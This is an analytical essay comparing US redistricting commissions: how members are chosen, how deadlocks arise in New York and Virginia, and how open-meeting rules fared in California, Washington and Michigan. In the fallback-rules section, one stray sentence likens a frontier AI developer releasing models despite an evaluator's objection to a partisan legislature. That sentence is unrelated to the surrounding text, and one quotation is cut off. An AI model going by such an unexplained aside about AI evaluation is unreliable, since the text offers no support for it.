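The states also differ in which candidates they exclude. California excludes candidates for state and federal office, Michigan those for any partisan office, and Colorado only those for the state legislature. California also excludes anyone who gave a candidate $2,000 or more in a single year, a threshold that rises with inflation. This rule applies to applicants' families, so a large donation from a sister-in-law nine years earlier can disqualify someone. Rudensky and Lo recommend excluding the relatives of current officials but warn against rules so strict that they shut out qualified people.

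Most of these states also require a stable party record, which makes it harder to pose as an independent. The California Constitution requires members to have kept the same party registration, or none, for five years and to have voted in two of the last three statewide general elections. The California Citizens Redistricting Commission already tells people who hope to serve in 2030 to keep the same registration from 2025 (*2030 California Citizen Redistricting Commission Requirements*). Arizona requires the same registration for three years. Michigan has no such rule, and its applicants only state their affiliation under oath.

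Exclusion rules can miss the people with the clearest interest in the outcome. Before Arizona formed its commission in 2011, the Republican leaders of both legislative chambers challenged three of the 25 nominees, arguing that they held public office. In *Adams v. Commission on Appellate Court Appointments*, the Arizona Supreme Court removed two directors of irrigation districts because those districts are legally part of the state's government. It kept a law professor who served as a judge for two Native American tribes because tribal courts are not. The court noted that the rule would not exclude relatives or staff of sitting politicians, who have a much clearer interest in the map than an irrigation official does.

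A cooling-off period is a set time during which a person may not move between a regulated party and the body that judges it. The exclusions above impose one before service, and three of the states also impose one afterwards. Without the second, a commissioner could draw a convenient district and then run in it, or do a political party a favour in the hope of a job.

California bars commissioners from elected office for ten years after their appointment, and from appointed office, lobbying and paid work for legislators for five years. Michigan bars them from partisan elected office in the state for five years but doesn't restrict lobbying. Arizona bars them from state and local office and from paid lobbying during their term and for three years afterwards. Because they serve until the next commission forms a decade later, Arizona's ban lasts about thirteen years.

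None of these rules can reliably keep a former commissioner out of Congress. In the irrigation case, the Arizona court said that a state has no power to disqualify candidates for federal office. By that reasoning, California's ban would be hard to enforce against a commissioner who ran in one of the congressional districts the commission drew.

### How much does selection matter?

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University that supports redistricting reform, makes the strongest claim for the importance of selection. Its *Redistricting Commissions: What Works*, written before the 2018 reforms in Michigan and Colorado, concluded that the strength and independence of the selection process was "by far" the most important factor in a commission's success.

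The Brennan Center interviewed more than 100 people involved in redistricting in places with commissions. Its case studies covered seven states, including Arizona, California, New Jersey and Washington, and three cities. It found that people were much less satisfied with commissions, and trusted their maps less, where elected officials chose the members or played a large part in choosing them.

The interviews can show why participants trusted one process more than another, but participants' satisfaction doesn't show that a map was fair, and people who lost a dispute may blame the way members were chosen. The commissions also differed in size, voting rules and mapping criteria, so the study can't isolate the effect of selection. It gives even less support to any particular selection method. The Brennan Center called a random element in selection a useful safeguard but not an absolutely necessary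 one.

Rudensky and Lo, writing for the same organisation in 2019, were more cautious about the importance of selection. They say strict eligibility rules and clear mapping criteria can largely make up for a more political appointment process. This matters in states without ballot initiatives, where legislators have to approve any reform and may insist on choosing members.

The next round of redistricting offered some support for the earlier finding. Hammitt, Leeper and Mulji reviewed that round in *Redistricting Commissions in the 2021 Redistricting Cycle*, written for the Campaign Legal Center, another group that favours reform. They judged the commissions of Arizona, California, Colorado and Michigan by far the best at resisting partisan influence. In Washington, party appointees relied on partisan legislative staff and negotiated in secret. This evidence also comes from case studies,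 and the four successful commissions had full authority over the map as well as more independent members, so their independence may not fully explain their success.

### The independent chair in Arizona

Every decision of Arizona's commission needs three votes, so the chair decides whenever the parties split two against two. In early 2011, the two Republicans and two Democrats unanimously chose Colleen Mathis, a registered independent, as chair. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's later opinion in *Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission v. Brewer*, she then sided with the Democrats in two 3–2 votes, one in June to hire the mapping consultant Strategic Telemetry and one in October to approve the draft maps.

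Republicans complained that the firm had Democratic ties and that the draft congressional map favoured Democrats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Jan Brewer, Arizona panel battle over redistricting* (2011). ABC News reported in *Ariz. Court Sides with Dems in Redistricting* (2011) that the draft could have given at least one Republican member of Congress a harder race and Democrats a clear chance at the state's new seat.

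Arizona's governor can remove a commissioner who has seriously neglected the job, committed gross misconduct or become unable to serve, if two-thirds of the Senate agrees. On 26 October, Governor Jan Brewer, a Republican, sent all five members a list of allegations and gave them until the following Monday morning to reply. On 1 November, the secretary of state, acting for Brewer while she was out of the state, dismissed Mathis, saying she had failed to do business in public and had not properly considered competitive districts. He called the legislature into special session at 4:45 p.m., and by 6:35 p.m. the Senate had approved the removal by 21 votes to 6. Approval required 20 votes in the 30-member chamber.

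The commission went to court three days later. Brewer and the Senate argued that judges could not review the removal, just as they could not review an impeachment. The court disagreed. Arizona's constitution gives the legislature the "sole" power to impeach, and an impeachment requires a trial, with senators under oath and the chief justice presiding. The rule for removing commissioners has none of these safeguards, and voters had created the commission to take redistricting out of politics. The judges found that neither of the governor's grounds met the constitutional standard. They reinstated Mathis on 17 November, 16 days after her dismissal.

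Mathis's lawyer told the court that without her reinstatement the commission would become "a laughable joke", as Fronteras Desk reported in *AZ Supreme Court Reinstates Redistricting Chair*. Her removal would at least have cost the Democrats their majority. The four remaining members would have had to choose a new chair from a list of three, and if they couldn't agree, the nominating commission would have chosen one. Mathis was reinstated because the rules required specific grounds for removal and the court was willing to enforce them.

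The case also shows how hard it is to identify a false independent, someone who claims to be neutral but reliably supports one party. Mathis's votes fit that description, but they also fit an honest chair who twice found the Democrats' case better. A tiebreaker has to side with one party, and the other has a reason to call that bias. The Brennan Center found that people were especially dissatisfied with commissions that rely on a tiebreaker. That problem comes from the voting rules as much as from how members are chosen.

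In October 2020, before the next round, the Democratic minority leaders of both chambers sued the nominating commission, claiming that some of its nominees were ineligible. According to the American Redistricting Project, a judge refused six days later to halt the selection, and the case went no further. Leaders of both parties have now sued over Arizona's list, which is unsurprising when the choice of one person can decide the map.

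A partisan posing as an independent does less damage in a larger commission that chooses members by lottery. Suppose a party in Michigan persuades loyalists to apply as independents, and they make up 10% of the independent volunteers. Volunteers fill about 40 of the 80 independent places in the pool, so about four finalists would be loyalists. On average, they would win 0.25 of the five independent seats, and the other party could use its strikes to remove all four.

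### Amateurs and their advisers

Excluding people with political experience leaves a commission whose members have mostly never drawn a map. Torchinsky and Polio worry that decisions will fall to bureaucrats or "politically connected consultants" whom voters can't remove. In Michigan, the elected secretary of state provides the commission's technical services, which they suggest could include choosing the people who actually draw the maps. In California, opponents asked the state supreme court in 2021 to make the commission dismiss its lawyers, claiming the lawyers had an interest in the districts.

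The Brennan Center's interviewees generally thought that citizen commissioners had done a competent job, but some doubted that later commissions would be as good without a serious effort to recruit applicants. Even competent members can depend on their advisers, because an expert who prepares the options can influence the choice without voting.

States can limit this influence by controlling who hires the experts. Colorado's commissioners work with non-partisan staff from the legislature's research and legal offices. Michigan requires votes from at least one Democrat, one Republican and one independent to hire or dismiss a consultant. Under that rule, Arizona's commission could not have hired Strategic Telemetry, because both Republicans voted against it. Rudensky and Lo also recommend public bidding in which every bidder discloses past work for parties and candidates.

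### Do commissioners answer to anyone?

Torchinsky and Polio mainly object that independence reduces accountability. Voters can remove legislators who draw a bad map, but not commissioners. They argue that even the heads of federal agencies usually answer to a president who can dismiss them. They judge commissions by who chooses and removes the members, who controls the budget, how much say elected officials have over the map, and how far voting rules and courts limit the members' power. On this view, each further degree of separation makes a commission less accountable "almost by definition". They rank Michigan, California and Arizona among the least accountable, and Virginia and Iowa among the better ones.

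Much of the disagreement is about whether politicians' influence counts as oversight or capture. Rudensky and Lo count the legislature's power to cut a commission's budget as a route to capture, while Torchinsky and Polio see it as a deterrent and a cure for overreach. Michigan's constitution limits this power, in line with Rudensky and Lo's view. It guarantees the commission at least a quarter of the general budget of the secretary of state's office, and the state must cover members' costs if the legislature doesn't provide enough.

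Elections are also a weak check on redistricting, because a successful gerrymander protects the people voters would need to remove. This argument is strongest where one party controls the whole process and weaker where the parties share power.

Voters can also hold a commission to account without electing its members. In California, they can force a referendum on a finished map, and if they reject it, the state supreme court appoints experts to redraw it. In 2010, they voted down a proposal to abolish the commission. Michigan's commission must explain its decisions in a report, include any dissents, and publish enough data for an outsider to reproduce its work.

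Torchinsky and Polio are right that these checks apply to the map more than to the people who drew it. In Michigan, only the commission can dismiss a member, by a vote of ten of its 13 members, and a member who never plans to run for office has little to fear from voters. They blame this insulation for the closed meetings that Michigan's commission held in 2021. But legislators also draw maps behind closed doors, even though they face elections.

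## Does partisan balance produce fair maps or deadlock?

Commissions with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans have produced both. In 2021, the commissions in New York and Virginia deadlocked, and court-appointed experts drew the maps for the next elections. California, Colorado and Michigan also give the parties equal numbers of seats, but their commissions adopted maps in time for the 2022 elections.

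"Balance" can mean two things. On some commissions, two party teams hold all or nearly all the seats and must reach a deal. On others, unaffiliated members hold about a third of the seats, and a map needs votes from more than one group. The table shows the rules in 2021, most of them as Hammitt and colleagues describe them.

| State | Members | Unaffiliated | Votes needed for a map | Must each group contribute votes? |
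|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 14 | 4 (29%) | 9 | Yes, three from each party and three unaffiliated |
| Colorado | 12 | 4 (33%) | 8 | Only the unaffiliated members, who must supply two |
| Michigan | 13 | 5 (38%) | 7 | Yes, two from each party and two unaffiliated |
| Arizona | 5 | 1 (20%) | 3 | No |
| New Jersey (Congress) | 13 | 1 (8%) | 7 | No |
| New York | 10 | 2 (20%), in name only | 7 | Yes, two appointees of each party |
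| Virginia (Congress) | 16 | 0 | 12 | Yes, at least four from each party |

This New York rule applies in years when one party controls both chambers of the legislature. Virginia requires votes from six of the eight legislators and six of the eight citizens on its commission.

In Colorado, neither party can block a map alone, because the other party's four members and the four unaffiliated members have eight votes, enough to pass one. The two parties together also have eight votes, but they need at least two unaffiliated members to pass a map. A party that refuses to negotiate therefore risks a map drawn without it. In New York and Virginia, either party's members can stop any map by voting together.

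### New York

Legislative leaders appoint eight of New York's ten commissioners, and those eight choose the last two, who are supposed to be independent. Since the choice needs support from both sides, the easiest deal is for each side to pick one. That happened in 2021, and each of the two then voted with the party that had picked them. The commission was effectively split five to five, and by September it had published two rival sets of maps.

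Negotiations broke down that winter, according to the opinion by Janet DiFiore, then the state's chief judge, in *Harkenrider v. Hochul* (2022). The Republican appointees said that the two sides had already agreed on many district lines when the Democrats refused to continue unless the talks started from the Democratic maps. Under the state constitution, a commission that can't get seven votes for a plan sends the legislature whichever plan has the most support. Each side's plan had five votes, so both went to the legislature, which rejected them.

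The commission then had 15 days to submit a second plan. On 24 January 2022, a day before the deadline, it announced that it was deadlocked and would submit nothing. Democrats, who held large majorities in both chambers, wrote and passed their own maps within a week, without consulting the Republicans. The governor signed them on 3 February. The new law also overrode an earlier rule that the legislature's changes to a commission's plan could affect no more than 2% of the people in any district.

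A group of voters sued the same day. They argued that the legislature had no power to draw a map until it had received and rejected a second plan, and that the congressional map was a gerrymander. Their expert, Sean Trende, compared that map with 5,000 and then 10,000 simulated maps and concluded that it probably cut the Republicans from eight seats to four. The state's experts replied that the map had more Republican districts than the simulated ones, but several admitted they hadn't analysed how competitive those districts were.

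On 27 April, the state's highest court ruled for the voters on both points and struck down the congressional and state Senate maps. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Harkenrider v. Hochul*, the trial court had appointed Jonathan Cervas on 18 April as special master, an outside expert who draws a map for a court. Hammitt and colleagues report that his congressional map scored clearly better than the legislature's on measures of partisan fairness.

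The map lasted for one election. In December 2023, the same court ordered the commission to send the legislature a second plan by 28 February 2024, according to the American Redistricting Project. This time the commissioners approved a plan by nine votes to one. The legislature rejected it and passed its own version with minor changes.

Both sides could hope to gain from the original deadlock. Michael Li of the Brennan Center, whom Hammitt and colleagues quote, argues that the rules gave Republican appointees a reason to hold out. The Democratic legislature could draw the map it liked after rejecting two plans from the commission, but if there was no second plan to reject, the map might go to the courts. Democrats could hope that the legislature would take over anyway, as it did at first. The constitution didn't clearly say whether the courts or the legislature would draw the map. By 2024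 the court had closed off both routes, which may help explain the 9–1 vote.

### Virginia

Virginia's voters created their commission in 2020, with four legislators and four citizens from each party. Party leaders picked the legislators, and retired judges chose the citizens from lists those leaders drew up.

The commission's members voted unanimously to tell the mapmakers to ignore political data and incumbents' addresses. But they couldn't agree on a single team of lawyers or mapmakers, so they hired a legal team and a mapmaking team for each party. One citizen member later called this "unworkable". No instruction on how to use racial data won even a simple majority, so the mapmakers received none.

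In October 2021, the commission split eight to eight over which state legislative maps to use as a starting point. Three of the Democratic citizen members, including the co-chair, walked out. The members then argued about how many of the 11 congressional seats each party should get. One motion proposed five Democratic seats, four Republican and two competitive. Another proposed five, five and one. Both failed eight to eight, although they differed by a single seat.

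Some citizens tried to resolve the deadlock, but accounts of the meetings suggest that citizens on both sides often deferred to the legislators, who knew far more about redistricting. The legislators also had a personal stake in the state legislative maps because they would run in the new districts.

When the commission missed its deadline, the task passed to the Virginia Supreme Court. The court had to appoint two special masters, one from a list supplied by each party's legislative leaders, and the two had to submit a single set of maps. The court adopted their maps unanimously. Kathay Feng of Common Cause thought the failed commission had still helped, because its work left the court a record to draw on. The new maps were more competitive for Republicans than the old ones.

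Two experts sponsored by opposing parties agreed on maps when 16 commissioners could not. Unlike the commissioners, the experts worked for a court and had no seats to defend. They also had nowhere obvious to send a disagreement.

### The commissions that agreed

California's commission adopted its 2021 maps unanimously. Its members worked on one set of maps from the beginning and settled disputes about particular districts as they went. Colorado's commissions approved the congressional and state House maps by 11 votes to one and the state Senate map unanimously. The commissions still had heated arguments along partisan lines, according to Feng.

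Michigan's vote was closer. The congressional map passed eight to five, with support from four unaffiliated members, two Democrats and two Republicans. It needed at least two votes from each party, so it would have failed if one of those Democrats or Republicans had voted against it. Three other commissioners said the map was their second choice. The state Senate map passed nine to four and the state House map 11 to two.

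These votes show that a map was acceptable to people from different parties, which isn't the same as being fair. Two scholars writing in The Conversation in 2021 checked the three congressional maps on Michigan's final shortlist against a neutral benchmark, which gave each party a share of seats equal to the share of the population living in counties it had carried in recent elections. The benchmark gave Democrats 6.6 of the 13 seats. Two of the maps also gave them 6.6, and the third gave them 6.8.

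The benchmark is crude because it counts everyone in a county for the party that won there. Compared with the simulated maps described earlier, Michigan's adopted map did lean somewhat Democratic. A map can also be unlawful even when commissioners agree on it. A federal court later found that some of the commission's state legislative districts around Detroit were racial gerrymanders.

The voting rules alone don't explain why these commissions agreed. California's map needed three of the four unaffiliated votes, so two unaffiliated members could have blocked it. In Virginia, three legislators could block a congressional map, and two state senators could block a state Senate map. Yet only Virginia's commission deadlocked. Size doesn't explain the difference either, because Virginia's commission was the largest of the commissions.

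Hammitt and colleagues think the unaffiliated members made the difference, because they belonged to neither side and made the commissions feel less divided. This is plausible, but the same commissions also kept politicians out, and five or six cases are too few to tell which feature mattered more. New York's experience shows that calling members independent is not enough if the parties pick them.

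### Commissions with a tie-breaking chair

A commission can also avoid deadlock by having an odd number of members. For New Jersey's congressional commission, each party's leaders choose six members, and those 12 choose a thirteenth. If they can't agree, the state supreme court chooses. In Montana, legislative leaders appoint four members, who choose a fifth as chair, and the state supreme court makes the choice if they can't.

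Cain argues that a tie-breaker can push both parties towards the middle. In New Jersey, each party's team presents a plan and revises it over several rounds, competing for the tie-breaker's vote. The tie-breaker sets goals, such as more competitive seats or less partisan bias, and the plan that best meets them should win.

Suppose there are ten seats and the tie-breaker wants an even split. If one party proposes a map with eight seats for itself and the other proposes one with six for itself, the second map wins because it is closer to even. The first party would have done better with a more moderate proposal, and both parties know this in advance.

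The parties lose their incentive to compromise if the tie-breaker decides on grounds other than the maps' merits. In 2021, New Jersey's tie-breaker said that both parties had applied his standards well, but that he chose the Democratic map "simply because in the last redistricting map it was drawn by ...". If the parties expect to take turns winning, the one whose turn it is can ask for more, and the other gains nothing by compromising.

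A tie-breaker whom one party trusts to take its side has a similar effect. That party only has to satisfy one person, while the other has more to gain from attacking the tie-breaker or preparing a lawsuit than from negotiating. Arizona's chair sided with the Democrats in both disputed votes in 2011. In 2021, a different chair joined the Republicans to pass the state legislative map over both Democrats' objections, and most other decisions also split three to two. The congressional map passed unanimously, but the Democrats still questioned the chair's motives.

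Depending on one person also gives that person's preferences a lot of weight. The 2021 chair especially wanted to make her home district highly competitive and to keep Yavapai County in a single district, although the maps split many other counties.

Cain proposes combining New Jersey's competition with a citizen commission that has several unaffiliated members. Anyone could submit a plan, and the commissioners would judge the plans instead of drawing their own. The law would set the criteria at least four years in advance, before anyone could be sure which party the criteria would help. Cain ran a redistricting this way in Oakland, California, in 1993 and found that it kept the city council mostly out of the political fighting. A city council has much less at stake than two national parties, so the method might not work as well for a congressional map.

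### What happens if nobody agrees

A party's willingness to compromise depends on what it expects to get if talks fail. An invented example shows why.

Parties A and B are dividing ten seats, and each can block a map. Each would give up half a seat to avoid the delay, cost and uncertainty of a deadlock. So if a party expects five seats under the fallback rule, it will accept any map that gives it at least 4.5 on average. The parties can reach a deal only if the minimums they will accept add up to ten or less.

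| If talks fail | A expects | B expects | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court draws the map, and both expect it to be neutral | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes, at about five seats each |
| A's legislature draws the map | 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | Yes, but only at about seven seats for A |
| A court draws the map, and each party expects it to be friendly | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | No |
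| The rules are unclear, so A expects its legislature to decide and B expects a court | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | No |

In the second case, the commission agrees on a map, but it is as lopsided as the one the legislature would have drawn. A frontier AI developer would be in Party A's position if it were free to release a model whenever it and its evaluator failed to agree.

The third case resembles Virginia. Hammitt and colleagues believe that each party there expected to do better in court than by negotiating. Both parties can expect a court to favour them, even though it can't favour both. Cain reports that political practitioners commonly believe judges favour the party that nominated or elected them. There is some evidence for this, since one study found that federal district judges were less likely to vote against their own party's redistricting plans. The fourth case resembles New York.

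A fair and competent fallback can therefore make deadlock more likely. Virginia's court protected voters from the consequences of the deadlock by producing maps that nobody had challenged in court by 2024, but a party that expects such a result loses little by refusing to compromise.

The fallback rule can't explain everything, though. California, much like Virginia, sends a failed map to its state supreme court, which appoints special masters, yet the two commissions had opposite results. The likely reason is that the bargaining example applies to people who want to win seats for a party. Someone who doesn't care which party gains has no reason to hold out for a friendlier court, so fallback rules matter most where party loyalists hold the votes.

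Michigan and Colorado have tried to design fallbacks that neither party would welcome. If Michigan's commission can't pass a map by the normal vote, each member may submit one, and all members rank the submissions. The map with the best overall ranking wins, as long as at least two members outside its author's group put it in the top half of their lists. If no map qualifies, the commission draws one at random from those submitted.

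Suppose, in the same ten-seat example, that four members submit maps giving Party A seven seats, four submit maps giving it three, and the five unaffiliated members submit maps that split the seats evenly. A random draw would give Party A five seats on average, (4 × 7 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 5) ÷ 13, but there is a 4 in 13 chance that it would get only three. A cautious party would therefore prefer a map that is certain to give it five seats. The ranking stage also rewards maps that members of other groups find acceptable. The commission never needed either stage in 2021, though Hammitt and colleagues think the ranking rule encouraged members to support widely acceptable maps.

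If Colorado's commission deadlocks, the non-partisan staff's map goes to the state supreme court for approval. Politicians control neither the map nor the review. This fallback is also untested.

Some fallback rules penalize maps passed without bipartisan support by making them expire sooner. In Ohio, the majority party can pass a map without the other party's support, but the map lasts only four years instead of ten. Kirschenbaum's *A Turn to Process* points out that this gives the majority little reason to compromise when it is confident it will still be in power four years later.

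### Agreeing to protect each other

Two parties can also agree too easily. A map with five safe seats for each party is unbiased but has no close races. Two party teams would still have reason to prefer it to a map with four safe seats each and two competitive ones, because it removes the risk of losing the competitive seats.

Cain writes that a bipartisan commission's balanced membership and supermajority rules are the best protection against a map that favours one party, but that they risk deadlock and tend to encourage safe seats for both parties. Similarly, Kirschenbaum writes that backup commissions can push a divided legislature to settle on a map both parties like because it protects their incumbents.

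Cain's main example is the California legislature's 2001 redistricting. Democrats controlled the whole process and could have drawn an aggressive gerrymander, but they already held a comfortable number of seats, and voters had overturned an earlier Democratic map in a 1982 referendum. The party therefore chose a map that kept its gains and gave Republicans enough safe seats to keep the issue off the ballot.

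When the citizen commission replaced those districts in 2011, the predicted share of competitive congressional seats rose from 5% to 18%. The share rose much less in the state legislature, from 11% to 15% in the Senate and from 11% to 14% in the Assembly. The commission drew its maps without data on party support. Cain notes that the old congressional map was so extreme that almost any neutral process would have improved it.

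Bipartisan deals have defenders. In *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973), the US Supreme Court allowed a plan designed to give each party seats roughly in proportion to its statewide support. Cain finds only thin evidence for critics' claim that safe seats make politicians more extreme.

A deal between the parties can also harm other groups. Washington's four voting commissioners, two from each party, missed their deadline but reached a compromise. A federal court later found that their legislative map violated the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a district in the Yakima Valley where Latino voters had a fair chance to elect their preferred candidate. Hammitt and colleagues blame a bargain in which each side pursued its party's priorities.

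The usual statistics can miss this problem. The efficiency gap compares the parties with each other, so a map that protects both can score zero. The leeway score has the same limitation, because McCartan and colleagues treat redistricting as a game in which one party's gain is always the other's loss. To detect such a deal, researchers have to count the competitive seats and compare that number with the number in simulated maps.

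Unaffiliated members can prevent such a deal if a map needs their votes to pass. California requires three of them to support a map, and Colorado and Michigan require two. Virginia's commission had no unaffiliated members, so the two parties could have passed any map that suited them both.

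## Does openness prevent capture?

Openness makes some kinds of capture harder but doesn't prevent it. Public meetings and records have helped outsiders find out when commissioners bargained or took advice in private. They work less well against witnesses who hide whom they represent, and they reveal little about the staff and advisers who prepare the information a commission uses.

### What commissions must disclose

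Disclosure rules usually cover a commission's meetings, its contact with outsiders, the material behind its drafts and the reasons for its final map. Michigan's constitution, for example, requires the commission to hold at least ten public hearings before it draws any plans. The commission must then publish at least one plan for each type of district, with the data and "supporting materials" behind it, and hold at least five more hearings. Before voting, it must publish the plans it intends to vote on and allow 45 days for comments. It must do all its business at open meetings that people can watch live, and explain its final choice in a written report.

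Michigan's commissioners and staff may not discuss redistricting with the public outside an open meeting, although commissioners may gather information in writing or at a forum announced in advance. California's may discuss it with outsiders only at public hearings. Sadhwani (2022), a political scientist who served on the commission that drew California's 2021 maps, writes in *Independent Redistricting* that the commission must also post all its documents. She adds that the law limits private conversations between its members.

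Colorado also requires anyone paid to lobby its commissions for or against a map to report the payment and its source within 72 hours.

Washington's constitution had no comparable rules. The state's commission came under its general open-meetings law, which also applies to city councils.

### California, 2011

California's first citizen commission relied heavily on testimony about "communities of interest", groups whose shared social or economic interests are a reason to keep them in one district. It interpreted the term broadly, even counting areas that shared "intense beach recreation", so anyone who wanted a particular district line could look for a community to justify it.

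ProPublica's *How Democrats Fooled California's Redistricting Commission* (December 2011), by Olga Pierce and Jeff Larson, draws on internal emails, memos and interviews to describe how Democrats used public testimony to promote the district lines they wanted. On 16 March that year, members of California's congressional delegation met at Democratic Party offices. An aide, Alexis Marks, wrote afterwards that one of their early tasks was to work out "how to best organize communities of interest". Democrats then recruited voters, local officials, unions and community groups to testify for those lines without disclosing their ties to the party.

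The clearest example comes from San Joaquin County, east of San Francisco:

1. Republicans wanted a district that kept the county whole and added conservative areas to the south.
2. In early April, an anonymous Facebook page called OneSanJoaquin began urging residents to ask for a united county, and offered them maps and ready-made testimony. Paul Mitchell, a consultant working for the Democratic congressman Jerry McNerney, had drawn the maps.
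3. The maps appeared to suit Republicans. However, the Voting Rights Act protected a Latino district to the south, so a united county could only get enough people by taking in Democratic areas nearer San Francisco.
4. More than a dozen people submitted the ready-made testimony, and the commission created a district of this kind. McNerney had won his old seat by one point in 2010. By the party's own analysis, the same election in the new district would have given him a seven-point win.

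Some of the people who sent in that testimony may have sincerely wanted a united county. Staged testimony is hard to identify because an organiser can find real residents who agree with a request but don't know its purpose.

In the Los Angeles area, the Asian American Education Institute asked the commission to put the town of Rosemead, Congresswoman Judy Chu's political base, in her district. The institute had no full-time employees, and a consultant who had worked on Chu's campaigns had registered its website. Its witness was a lobbyist who lived in Sacramento, 400 miles from the district. The commission drew the district as the institute wanted. Chu's office said that she had not hired the consultant for redistricting.

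The commissioners had little chance of catching all of this. They received about 30,000 pieces of testimony and documents, and ProPublica found that they often had to rely on memory because nobody had organised the material properly. They also chose not to look at party data, against a mapping consultant's advice. Without the data, they couldn't favour a party on purpose, but couldn't see which party would gain from a witness's proposal either.

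### How much did the staged testimony change?

The commission's chair, Stan Forbes, replied in *A statement from Commissioner Stan Forbes* that the commissioners had known partisans would try to influence them and had not let this sway them unduly. He added that the state supreme court had dismissed the lawsuits against the maps 7–0, and that using party registration data would have looked suspicious because the law barred partisan maps.

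Forbes also pointed out that the commission had put two powerful Democratic congressmen, Howard Berman and Brad Sherman, in the same district. An article in the Jewish Journal (2011) criticised ProPublica for leaving this out. Most of the state's Democratic House delegation backed Berman, so a party that controlled the district lines would probably have tried to avoid the contest.

Other observers also doubted that the campaign had decided the map. A Los Angeles Times editorial (2011) found "scant evidence" that the campaign had made the process illegitimate. *Adventures in Redistricting* (Mac Donald, 2012) reports that Tony Quinn, a Republican commentator, had predicted maps with a liberal bias but found no evidence of partisanship in the finished ones.

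ProPublica cited an internal party projection that Democrats would gain six or seven congressional seats, when they had been expecting one or two at most. In 2012, they gained four, going from 34 of the state's 53 seats to 38. A rough efficiency gap helps to put that result in context. If every district has the same turnout, the gap is the party's share of seats above 50%, minus twice its share of votes above 50%. Democrats won about 72% of the seats, and Barack Obama won about 62% of the two-party vote in the state:

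(72 − 50) − 2 × (62 − 50) = −2%

The result is a gap of about 2% in the Republicans' favour, or roughly one seat. Cain's figures also showed that the map was more competitive than the one it replaced. These results are hard to reconcile with a statewide Democratic gerrymander, but the campaign could still have won the party a seat or two. A statewide score can't show what the map would have looked like without the staged testimony.

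Statewide scores also miss harm to particular places. To make room for Rosemead, the commission moved South El Monte, an 85% Latino town, into a richer and much less Latino district across the mountains. It also split Little Saigon, the country's largest Vietnamese community, after hearing from supporters of Congresswoman Loretta Sanchez, including a former member of her staff and a guest at her wedding.

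The commission held its hearings in public, but the party's planning became known through internal emails. Disclosure rules that apply only to a commission can't reveal who organised its witnesses. Colorado's rule would cover a paid consultant or lobbyist, but not a wedding guest who testified for free.

### Washington, 2021

In Washington, the commissioners themselves avoided public view. The four party appointees choose a nonvoting chair, and a map needs three of their votes. If the commission doesn't approve one by 15 November, the state supreme court takes over.

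The commission held 17 public outreach meetings and 22 regular meetings before its final bargaining at a hotel in Federal Way, near Seattle. The Thurston County Superior Court's *Consent Decree and Final Judgment* (2022) sets out the facts that both sides in the later lawsuits accepted. Three voting commissioners make a quorum, which would have required a public meeting, so they negotiated in pairs of one Democratic and one Republican appointee. One pair worked on the congressional map and the other on the legislative map, and members of the same party kept each other informed.

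On 15 November, the commissioners opened a public meeting online at 7 p.m. and left it within minutes. They came back six times with updates but spent more than four hours out of view. They approved a congressional plan at 11:59:28 p.m. and a legislative plan 19 seconds later, both unanimously and without discussion. No final maps existed. The commissioners were voting on "frameworks" that nobody had put in final written form, and each had their own understanding of them.

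Partisan staff from the legislature then completed the maps, which went online at about 9:15 p.m. the next day. Augustine (2021) gave the supreme court a timeline in *Sworn Declaration of Sarah Augustine, Chair of the Washington State Redistricting Commission*. She stated that, to the best of her knowledge, no negotiation had taken place after the meeting. She also said that she had not seen the maps until they were online. In Crosscut's *Watchdogs sue WA redistricting panel over secret deal making* (2021), however, three legislative staff members said that commissioners had made many decisions about the lines after midnight. In the settlement, the commissioners accepted that they had watched the staff finish the maps and given input.

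The supreme court accepted Augustine's account on 3 December. It held that the commission had voted by the constitutional deadline but had missed a separate legal deadline for sending its plan to the legislature. The court didn't rule on whether the commission had broken the open-meetings law.

The activist Arthur West and the Washington Coalition for Open Government both sued over the secrecy. In early 2022, the commissioners admitted breaking the law. Passing information between the pairs had created an illegal "serial meeting", in which a majority reached agreement without gathering in one room. Each commissioner paid a $500 penalty, and the commission agreed to pay about $120,000 towards the coalition's legal costs.

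But the maps stayed in force. The coalition's president said that neither the supreme court nor the legislature wanted to invalidate them so close to the 2022 elections (Santos, 2022, *WA redistricting panel admits it broke the law. What now?*). A $500 penalty is a weak deterrent against a secret deal that can last ten years.

The settlement bars future commissions from negotiating a framework in private and requires them to publish complete maps before a vote. It sets no minimum time between publication and the vote, so under the settlement alone, a future commission could publish its map minutes before approving it. A bill described in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report SB 5560* would have required 72 hours, but it did not pass in 2022.

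### Michigan, 2021

Michigan's commission went into closed session on 27 October 2021 to discuss two memos from its lawyers, one on the Voting Rights Act and the other on the history of discrimination in the state and its effect on voting. The public had strongly criticised the commission's draft maps for having no majority-Black districts, especially around Detroit. News organisations asked for the memos and a recording of the session. The state attorney general concluded that the meeting should have been open, but the commission still refused to release them because lawyers' advice to a client is normally confidential.

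On 20 December 2021, in *The Detroit News, Inc v Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission*, the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the commission to release the recording and seven of ten memos. The four judges in the majority reasoned that the commission's main business is making maps, and that legal advice on how to draw a district is part of that business, much like advice from a statistician. Confidentiality between lawyers and clients comes from judge-made law, so it gives way to the constitution's demand for open meetings. The majority also feared that little would be left of the open-meetings rule if the prospect of a lawsuit were enough to justify secrecy.

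Three judges dissented, arguing that the constitution guarantees the commission legal representation, which normally includes confidential advice, and that voters would have said so if they had meant to exclude it. They would have had judges inspect the documents privately. A commission without confidential advice may be reluctant to ask its lawyers where a map is weak, since its opponents could use the answer in court.

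According to Michigan Public's *Redistricting commission releases private memos, tape of closed-door session* (2021), the lawyers told commissioners that most of what they were hearing about the Voting Rights Act was false. They said the law protects minority voters' ability to elect their preferred candidates but doesn't require districts where those voters are a majority. They criticised a report by the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, and asked commissioners not to talk publicly about "adding" or "subtracting" Black people. One commissioner, Brittni Kellom, warned her colleagues against dismissing what Detroit residents had told them.

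Sergio Martínez-Beltrán, a reporter for one of the outlets that sued, said in WKAR's *Released redistricting commission memos show private comments matched public positions* (2021) that the memos mostly repeated what the lawyers had already said in public. The closed session mattered more than the memos because the lawyers could discredit outside groups' arguments without those groups there to answer. The question they were discussing was serious, since a federal court later ruled against some of the Detroit districts.

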